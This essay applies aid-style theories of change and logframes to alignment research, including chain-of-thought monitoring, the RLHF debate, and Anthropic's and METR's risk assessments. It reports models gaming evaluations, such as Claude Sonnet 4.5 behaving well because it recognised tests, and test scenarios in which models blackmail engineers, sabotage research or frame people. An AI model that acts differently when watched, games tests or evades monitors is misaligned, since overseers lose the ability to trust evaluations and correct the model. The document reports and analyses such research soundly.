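
- **Documents.** Readers who don't know which group an office belongs to score the reasons and assumptions in its plan.
- **Decisions.** After a year, every office receives results from classroom visits in its own district. The researchers record what each office changes, and independent teachers judge whether the changes fit the results.
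- **Results for people.** Outside testers measure reading and arithmetic in all 200 districts. They include districts that abandoned their original plans, because dropping a bad idea may be one of the method's main benefits.

A rough formula gives the smallest difference in reading that such a trial could reliably detect:

difference ≈ 2.8 × spread × √(2 ÷ number of districts in each group).

"Reliably" here means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The spread is how much districts typically differ for reasons unrelated to the plan. If it is 10 percentage points, comparing the 100 districts that have a theory of change with the 100 that don't would reliably detect a difference as small as about 4 points. Comparing only the districts with regular reviews, 50 on each side, would detect one as small as about 5.6 points.

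But a much smaller benefit would still be worth having. Suppose a theory of change costs $15,000, about 2% of a project's $800,000 budget. If the project raises the share of children who can read by 15 percentage points, the theory of change pays for itself if it adds about 0.3 of a point. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 17,000 districts in each group. So the trial could find a large benefit or show that one is unlikely, but a null result would not show that theories of change are a waste of money.

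Decisions are easier to study. If 20% of offices without a theory of change respond sensibly to the classroom visits, and 40% of offices with one do, then 100 offices in each group are enough to detect the difference. Researchers could then estimate how much the better decisions improved results. In the earlier example, switching to coaching raised the number of teachers who used the new methods from 200 to 400. If every sensible response had the same effect, an average of 240 teachers per district would use the methods without a theory of change and 280 with one. That is a gain of about 17%, at a cost of 2% of the budget.

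## Alignment research drawn as a chain: weak links, adoption and side effects

AI researchers also talk about theories of change, often with a simple chain in mind. Alignment researchers study, for example, how to train a model to be honest, how to detect whether it is working against its users, and how to limit the damage if it is. Many want above all to prevent a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control.

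Several steps separate a research paper from that goal, and the table lists them for one line of work. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act, so a second model can read this "chain of thought" and look for signs of trouble.

| Step | Example | What must be true to reach the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Models that cheat on a task often write down that they mean to | Newer models do the same |
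| Method | A second model reads the reasoning and flags suspicious cases | It catches most cases, with few false alarms, at a price developers will pay |
| Adoption | A developer runs this monitor on its models | The monitor covers the uses where serious harm could begin, and someone acts on the flags in time |
| Safer system | Fewer harmful actions get through | A catastrophe would otherwise have come from a system like this one |
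| Goal | A catastrophe is less likely | |

In a logframe, the method would be an output and the safer system would be the purpose. Adoption needs its own row because the researchers may have no influence over it.

When Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, he described much the same plan for its first projects. The group would look for an algorithm that worked well in practice, that AI companies could adopt immediately, and that would leave people in a much better position to handle later alignment problems. He was fairly optimistic that companies would adopt it, and he planned to encourage them by publishing the ideas, talking to their staff, consulting for them, and advising people who were putting pressure on them. If the companies still declined, the field would at least have a proposal to campaign for. Few logframes list so many routes to adoption or describe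 what would be left if the main one failed.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, collects shorter versions in a yearly review of technical AI safety. The 2025 edition has about 800 links and gives most lines of work a theory of change of one or two sentences.

### Three short theories of change

One of these is about unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. According to Arb Research's summary, if a model has learned something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more harmful, unlearning can erase it more cheaply than retraining can, "thereby making the model safer".

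The word "thereby" combines several steps. The method has to remove the knowledge, not just hide it, and the knowledge has to stay out when someone trains the model further. An attacker must also be unable to get it elsewhere, for example by giving the model a textbook to read, and must have lacked knowledge to begin with, rather than equipment or skill. Elsewhere in the same review, Arb Research covers one of these points, noting that people can easily strip safety training out of a model whose weights anyone can download. The summary also mentions an alternative, which is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all.

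The entry on monitoring the chain of thought handles assumptions better. It states that the approach depends on models' written reasoning continuing to reflect what they are really doing. Training could undermine this, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to produce it and misbehave anyway. But the entry conflates detection with prevention when it says that supervisors can detect misbehaviour before it causes harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment of the dangers from its models, treats them separately. It describes some monitoring that happens after the event, and other measures that block an action. Monitoring after the event can help to prevent later incidents, but not the one it detects.

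The third example is reverse engineering, in which researchers try to work out a model's internal algorithm piece by piece. Arb Research writes that this would provide the knowledge "necessary to safely modify an AI's goals". Taken literally, this claim repeats the old USAID mistake of treating one route as the only one. The same review also covers steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity directly, often without a full account of how the model works. Steering may not be safe enough for a very capable model, as a defender of reverse engineering could reply, but that depends on how safe a change has to be, which the summary doesn't specify.

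The entry on "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of models by training on their outputs, lists about a dozen assumptions but hardly any steps. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment full time. The assumptions include that progress will be smooth, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training a model towards what people want will also steer it away from what they don't want. A funder could use the list to decide which assumption to test first, but it doesn't indicate how likely each one is.

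These summaries aren't contracts, and the researchers doing the work didn't write them. Arb Research says its reviewers are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each. A step may therefore be missing only from the summary. A funder can use the test to decide what to ask a research team, but not to judge whether the team has a good answer.

All three summaries describe what "we" or "supervisors" can do with a model, but none mentions that a company would have to decide to do it. For the most capable commercial models, only the developer can do most of these things.

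### Getting a developer to use the method

In aid, the linear model of uptake fails partly because ministries, professions and voters have to accept a finding before it is used. Far fewer people usually have to accept an alignment method. A handful of companies build the most capable models, their engineers read research papers, and they can often test a new method in weeks without waiting for a change in the law. A developer can switch on a monitor without the kind of approval the Kenyan paravets needed from rivals who would lose income.

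That makes adoption easy when a method is cheap or improves the product. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the money or usefulness given up to make a system safe. One agenda on Arb Research's list is a search for "negative alignment taxes", methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Companies need little persuading to use those. A safeguard that delays a release by two months is closer to the paravets' case, because somebody inside the company will lose by it.

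If only the more careful developers adopt a costly safeguard, it may not reduce the overall risk. Suppose two companies share the market. The careful one does 60% of the work that AI systems carry out, and its systems cause two serious incidents per million tasks. The careless one does the other 40% and causes four. The average is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 incidents per million tasks.

Now the careful company adopts a safeguard that halves its own rate to one, but slows it down so much that its share of the work falls to 30%. The average becomes

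0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1.

Incidents rise even though the safeguard works exactly as its inventors promised. They would have fallen if the careful company had kept more than 40% of the work, and they would have fallen much further, to 1.4, if both companies had halved their incident rates and kept their shares of the work. Researchers who develop a costly safeguard therefore have a strong interest in whether governments require it of everyone.

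Anthropic is relying on competition to have a similar effect. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, sets out its "basic theory of change". Anthropic tries to show that a company can build AI responsibly, which should raise the standard for the whole industry. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works far better if Anthropic's models are among the most capable.

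This theory assumes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safeguards more than they will speed up in response to its products, and that assumption belongs in the last column. The critic, Nathan Calvin, had pointed out that Anthropic had made $500 billion in deals for computing power and had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting a Californian AI law and strictly filtering dangerous biology. These are good evidence that Anthropic will give things up for safety, but weaker evidence for the theory of change, which depends on what its competitors do.

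### Researchers on the payroll

Many alignment researchers work for the developers. Arb Research lists safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and the companies' own staff do most of the iterative alignment work. The adoption link can then almost disappear, because the person who finds a problem may share an office with the person who can fix it. Researchers inside a company can also experiment on models that outsiders never see.

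But an employer can also influence what its researchers study and how they justify it. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and then at OpenAI from 2021, describes this in *What just happened?* (2026). One OpenAI project, WebGPT, taught a language model to browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague explaining that it counted as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. That argument was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT then became the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

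The explanation is hard to tell apart from a logframe written for a project that already exists, though it may have been sincere and isn't obviously wrong. An employee who wants to work on an exciting product can nearly always think of a way it might help safety. Ngo thinks people in the field did this often and seldom challenged one another, partly because they were afraid of criticising powerful people. Ngo admits to once voting down a post that criticised the field's attitude to AI companies, probably from fear that it would alienate OpenAI.

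In a comment on Ngo's essay, a member of ACS, a small independent research group, recalls that in early 2023 its staff saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning. The staff kept these ideas to themselves and continued working on theory. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and the commenter concluded that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". A funder that looks only at outputs would see a group that had published less than it could have.

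Another commenter replied that anyone who really expects AI to kill them should find such a sacrifice easy. The ACS researcher thought that most people's beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid job seems harmless, or even helpful, so they don't knowingly trade safety for money. If so, writing down one's assumptions before taking the job might help a little, because a written record makes it harder to forget what one used to believe.

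### A method that everyone adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest test for the simple chain. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

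This was partly alignment research because people can often recognise a good answer, but nobody can write down a complete rule for one. Christiano also saw it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right.

Christiano started working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, with AI agents learning simple behaviour in toy environments. A larger team then applied it to language models and finished its first project of that kind in 2019. Christiano's team improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and colleagues used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, which they thought was the fastest growth of any consumer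 app in 20 years.

A logframe for RLHF would have shown success at every step. Researchers delivered the method, developers adopted it, and models became better at doing what people asked. The table would have had no row for the surge of investment in AI or the race that began between companies. In the invented district, improving reading made arithmetic worse, and a test could measure how much. With RLHF, people still disagree about whether the side effect was large and whether alignment researchers caused it.

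### Did RLHF research do more harm than good?

Ngo argues that alignment researchers did so much to make AI more capable that the term "alignment research" lost most of its meaning. Christiano (2023) had already defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, posted two months after ChatGPT's launch. Ngo and Christiano disagree about only some premises of the case against RLHF.

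They largely agree that alignment researchers did much of the early work. Ngo traces this work through three companies. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", which meant Anthropic had to build the assistant before it could align it.

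The next premise is that RLHF made chatbots much more useful. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But Christiano thinks training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He thinks ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

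The evidence doesn't settle this. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its own testers, so their preferences probably exaggerate the improvement. Ngo also points to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which gave some unhinged answers and, according to Ngo, had no RLHF. But in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the claim that Sydney had no RLHF was only an outsider's guess, and one commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. RLHF probably helped most by preventing embarrassing answers, which matters a lot to a large company deciding whether to launch a product.

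The argument also assumes that RLHF would have come later without alignment researchers. Christiano is sure that somebody would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and he names John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. Habryka added that no other company had set up RLHF for commercial reasons before ChatGPT, leaving aside Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI.

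Ngo makes the same strong objection. Suppose three groups of alignment researchers are each about to build a good chatbot in 2022, and if none of them did, nobody would build one until 2024. Each group can truthfully say that its net effect is zero, because the other two would have gone ahead. Together they have brought the chatbot forward by two years. Ngo therefore advises people to choose as though they were deciding for many others in the same position. The example shows that "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse when that someone is a colleague who could say the same. It doesn't show that RLHF really would have come late without alignment researchers.

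Ngo and Christiano also disagree about whether faster progress was bad. Christiano argues that holding back RLHF would have created an overhang, in which people underestimate what AI can do and then catch up in a dangerous rush. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, so an early delay would gain little. Ngo replies that people can use this argument to defend speeding up whatever they work on, as long as they assume that something else will hold progress back later. But he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. The essay's main conclusion is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated aims should not be trusted with great power.

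As for the benefits, Christiano says that researchers had to build the basic method, RLHF, before they could find out where it fails, and that later proposals such as debate use the same ingredients. Ngo answers that the promised next step essentially never came. Christiano conceded in the comments that the follow-up work needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected before it became interesting, so researchers could have worked on something else while other people developed RLHF.

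One commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something earlier matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but this makes the missing next step more important. If the work brought RLHF forward by a year, it brought forward both the commercial race and the research that was supposed to build on RLHF. It was worth doing only if the extra year of research did more good than the extra year of racing did harm.

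### A side effect measured in weeks

In the same comments, Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate the size of the harm. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano accepted that this was possible, since it was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT would make very powerful AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

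These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would put it much lower, since he guessed that all his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Both men acknowledged that they were guessing. They also made their estimates early in 2023, when nobody could know how long the race would last or how much it would cost. But the estimates were useful because they turned an argument about whether RLHF was good or bad into one about quantities. A team could make similar estimates before it starts. If it expects a method to speed up AI by a week, it can ask what the method would have to achieve to justify that week, and what evidence would show that the estimate was too low.

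My own reading of the dispute wouldn't belong in a plan, but a planner has to act on some view of it, and some of the premises are stronger than others.

Ngo's best-supported point is that alignment researchers did not count their combined effects, and the weakest is the claim about how much RLHF itself added to ChatGPT. Christiano is probably right that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, but the benefits he expected from having it early have mostly not appeared.

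Ngo calls the general pattern "pessimization", meaning that an organisation devoted to some aim ends up causing the opposite. A reply, *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, objects that the usual reasons groups fail explain most such cases, so the concept adds little. The remedy for research planners is much the same on either view. The plan needs a place to list side effects, and somebody without a stake in the project should fill it in.

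### Why is the risk low?

A recent case shows why it can be a mistake to give alignment methods some of the credit when they reach developers and no catastrophe follows.

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some had. Alignment research can be credited with the last two points, but not with any limits on what the models can do.

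METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report had also relied partly on limited capabilities (METR, 2025).

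A low risk of catastrophe is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose a catastrophe requires a dangerously misaligned model, enough capability to do the damage, and safeguards that fail. The risk is then the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, so it can be low even when misalignment is likely.

| | Chance of capability: 1% | Chance of capability: 50% |
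|---|---|---|
| Without alignment research (40% misaligned, 50% safeguards fail) | 0.2% | 10% |
| With alignment research (20% misaligned, 50% safeguards fail) | 0.1% | 5% |

In the left-hand column the risk is low with or without alignment research, so an evaluator who sees only the 0.1% cannot tell whether the research achieved anything. The research has halved the risk in both columns, which is a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point while models are weak and five points once they are strong. Capability is an interacting factor, like the officials' commitment in the Jamaican project.

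This kind of safety may not last, because in the same figures the risk rises from 0.1% to 5% as capability grows, even with alignment unchanged. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Anthropic has already changed its own rating of this risk, which it previously called "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

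METR's conclusion is an expert judgment rather than a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though the reviewers say it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Other experts give alignment training more credit for current models' behavior. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. This is compatible with METR's view, since a model can behave well and also be too weak to cause a catastrophe if it behaved badly.

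Lower down the chain, attribution is easier than in most aid projects. A developer can train two copies of a model, one with a new method and one without, and compare how often they misbehave, whereas nobody can run the same district twice. The difference estimates the method's net effect on behaviour in the test. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, so the estimate may still mislead.

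## Measures and changes of plan in alignment research

In development aid, plans became rigid, indicators replaced the goals they measured, and filling in donors' forms took time that staff could have spent on the work. There is some evidence on whether alignment research has the first two problems, but very little on the third.

### From full understanding to nearer problems

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Many hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely, so that people could check them directly for hidden aims. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda leads, used to share this ambition, but announced in December 2025 that it had changed its plan. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes how it now chooses its work and urges other researchers to do the same.

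The team plans a "focused" project in five steps. One of its examples is about models that behave better when they notice they are being tested.

1. Start with a theory of change. People need to be able to test how well aligned future models are.
2. Choose a "North Star", a stepping stone towards that aim. Here it is to stop models from acting differently when tested.
3. Choose a proxy task, which researchers can test today and which should track progress towards the North Star. Here they take a current model that acts differently in tests and try to remove the difference.
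4. Try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Invent a new method only if these fail.
5. Keep asking whether the proxy task still tracks the North Star, and replace it if it doesn't.

In a logframe, the North Star would roughly be the purpose, and the proxy task would supply the indicator. But the district's donor can visit classrooms to see whether the purpose has been achieved, and nobody can yet test a future model. DeepMind also treats the indicator as the easiest part of the plan to replace, although in a grant contract it is often the hardest.

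The team's main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. When the group subtracted the difference from the model's activity, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. Teachers can also put on a good lesson when they know a visitor is coming, but there is no way to remove that knowledge and see how they would teach without it.

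The 8% may not be exact. If the subtracted pattern also contained ideas connected with misbehaviour, subtracting it may have caused some of what the researchers found. DeepMind doubts this happened but thinks researchers have to check for it.

The five steps also make this work look more planned than it was. By DeepMind's own account, it began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not much help during the research.

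Google DeepMind allows for this with "exploratory" projects, which start from curiosity. Researchers choose a promising setting and explore it for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They then look for a task that would show whether they have found something real. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, for another fixed period. In a companion post, DeepMind adds that such a project needs only one somewhat plausible story about how it could help, not a confident theory of change.

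In one exploratory project, researchers studying why models invent facts came across internal signals that seemed to switch on only for people and things the model knew about. When they changed the signals by hand to test this, the model made up answers where it would normally have said it didn't know, or claimed not to know the answers to simple questions.

### Why the team changed course

The team changed course partly because models had changed. Before 2025, researchers had seen almost no models that behaved differently because they noticed they were being tested, so there was little to study. But the team also says it made a mistake.

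The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a mixture of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will match an idea a person can recognise. The rewriting loses some information. The team reduced this loss but couldn't tell how much the reduction was worth, since nobody expected to eliminate the loss entirely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of 2024.

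Here an indicator had replaced a goal, though no payment, contract or donor encouraged it. The researchers could measure the loss and knew how to improve it, much as the district's manager can always count trained teachers.

The team learned more when it asked what people could do with autoencoders. It had predicted that detectors built from them would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as the signals for familiar people. The team still considers them useful, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them, so it cut back its own work on them.

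The DeepMind team asked whether it would still choose its old plan given what it now knew, decided it wouldn't, and published its reasons, which counts against the view that the plan had become a lock-frame. In the Central Asian water project, by contrast, objectives drifted because the people involved changed.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand models fully, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real misbehaviour, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems. Both reasons come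 from what the team has learned about recent models, and a revised plan ought to respond to that kind of evidence.

Two teams are a small sample, and a team that stuck with a failing plan would be unlikely to publish a post about it. Both teams work inside AI companies, and DeepMind's reports having a lot of autonomy. Neither describes having to amend a grant contract. The two cases show that researchers can change a plan when little commits them to it, but a university group whose grant names a target might find it much harder.

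### Does the proxy replace the goal?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post written in reply to DeepMind, argues that the new method will displace research aimed at understanding models. Researchers who look inside a model have to do extra work, yet on a proxy task they compete with people who merely reword a prompt. Projects that teach people something about models without improving a score get dropped, and eventually nobody asks about understanding as a separate question. The post advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

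DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. To succeed, the colleagues had to learn something true about the model. The task had a flaw, though, because the colleagues' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, and some colleagues solved the task largely by searching the text.

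The DeepMind team knows that its own measures can mislead. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes down that it should lie. The detector would get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases but miss a model that lied more carefully. The team therefore tells researchers to ask, before they adopt a task, whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress. Afterwards they should keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and try their methods on different kinds of data. Where no good proxy exists, the team usually prefers to wait. For instance, it thinks that models that reason in numbers instead of words may become very important, but that today's versions may be poor guides to later ones.

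These precautions are sensible, but most of them rely on researchers to find fault with a measure that their own results depend on. It is safer to add a separate test that nobody has tried to improve their results on.

### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared a test with separate audits at Anthropic. The test put a model into fictional dilemmas in which it could achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples.

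| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two kinds of training appeared to work equally well on this test alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on advice reduced misbehaviour in the audits, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not.

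Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5 is also the model whose 0% score turned out to reflect its ability to notice tests. Training on similar cases may have contributed to that ability, though Kutasov and colleagues did not examine this.

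Training on a test also makes the test less useful as a warning. Suppose 40% of new models are misaligned. Before training, a misaligned model passes the test 20% of the time and an aligned one 90% of the time. If a model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 40% to about 13%. After training on similar cases, misaligned models pass 95% of the time and aligned ones 99%, so a pass lowers the chance only to 39%.

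Some training that looked nothing like the test did help. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, along with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment, training on these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than giving it examples alone, and that doing both works best. The audits showed a difference that the original test had missed, although the experiments used older models and later models may learn to recognise audits too.

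### A case where better scores carried over

A benchmark can remain a useful measure even when researchers work towards it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them improve a model's scores on public benchmarks for ten kinds of safety failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the AI researchers had not used, in audits made up of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours to develop them.

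One likely reason is that the AI researchers had to improve on several benchmarks at once. There were three for privacy, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the study. A method that exploits a quirk of one benchmark will probably fail on the others. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that people already know how to measure. They deliberately left out harder problems for which a benchmark would be least trustworthy, such as supervising a system whose work people can't judge.

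Alignment researchers have an advantage over aid evaluators because they can often hold back a test at little cost, while the district's donor would have to pay for another survey. They lose this advantage if they use the spare test to choose between methods. A team that tries 100 methods and keeps whichever does best on it has turned the spare test into another target.

### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

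Richard Ngo, who criticised the field's work on RLHF, made a more basic objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He thinks reasoning about theories of change steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He argues that it is nearly impossible to name a theory of change in advance for the greatest breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories. They would have done even worse if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years.

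Lindsey's discovery about Sonnet 4.5 gives this some support, since it started with a question rather than a plan. But people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and we would need to know how many equally curious people found nothing. The studies of research that influenced policy have the same problem.

The objection also treats two demands as one. A theory of change forecasts how a discovery will be useful, while a proxy task can be just a prediction that tests whether an idea is true. Newton couldn't have forecast the uses of his theory, but he could easily have met the demand for a proxy task, because the theory predicted how planets and comets would move. DeepMind's exploratory projects can leave the proxy task until the end, and they need only a loose story about usefulness. Ngo's argument is therefore stronger against the two-week limit, since Darwin worked on his theory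 for about twenty years before he published it.

A time limit does less harm when good ideas show promise early. Suppose one idea in 20 is good, and pursuing any idea to a result takes 26 weeks. A researcher who never gives up early tries two ideas a year and succeeds about once in ten years. A second researcher drops every idea that has shown no promise after two weeks. If half of the good ideas show promise by then, and none of the bad ones do, the second researcher tries about 20 ideas a year and succeeds about once in two years. With these figures, the limit reduces the number of successes only if fewer than about one good idea in 12 shows promise within two weeks. Ngo could fairly reply that the most important ideas may be among the slow ones, so the number of successes is the wrong measure.

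DeepMind's team takes seriously the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive within two to five years, in which case a discovery that takes twenty years will come too late to help. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety at DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from smaller steps, and that such steps can greatly reduce the risk. Ngo answered that engineering without deeper understanding relies partly on luck and can easily do harm. Curiosity can also do harm, and another commenter blamed it for much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

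DeepMind's best reply is about how to divide the field's effort. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some researchers should do it. It suspects that too many already do, because they enjoy it, but finds it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering is overcrowded. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in Arb Research's yearly review, estimates that only 30 to 60 people work full time in the newer style. Ngo's argument gives funders a good reason not to demand a theory of change from every researcher, but no way to decide how many to exempt.

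### What funders ask for

There seems to be little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 on what funders of alignment research require in applications and reports. For aid, there are published rulebooks, surveys of charities and detailed studies of particular agencies. Without something similar for alignment grants, it is hard to tell how much time researchers spend on forms or whether they need permission to change a plan.

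The two company teams can't fill this gap. DeepMind's team denies that it changed its plans to prove itself useful to Google, but a team can face that kind of pressure without any paperwork.

In the same discussion, Ngo complained that most of the field was in effect trying to produce persuasive memos for politicians. Ngo later explained that the criticism was aimed mainly at other kinds of work, such as forecasting and some tests of models. This is one person's impression, and it concerns what researchers choose to work on more than the paperwork they have to do.

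The aid problem could also arise in alignment research. Suppose a funder gives a university group $300,000 for a year to halve the information that its autoencoders lose. After three months, the group finds that a much simpler method does everything it wanted from the autoencoders. If it switches, it will have to report a missed target, but if it carries on, it will spend another $225,000 improving a number that no longer matters. Its choice probably depends on how the funder treated the last grantee who changed a plan.

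Funders could make this easier to study by publishing their forms and their rules for changing a project. Someone independent could then ask grantees anonymously, as Bakewell and Garbutt asked charities, how they deal with their funders' requirements. The most useful question might be whether they have ever continued a project only because it was named in the grant.
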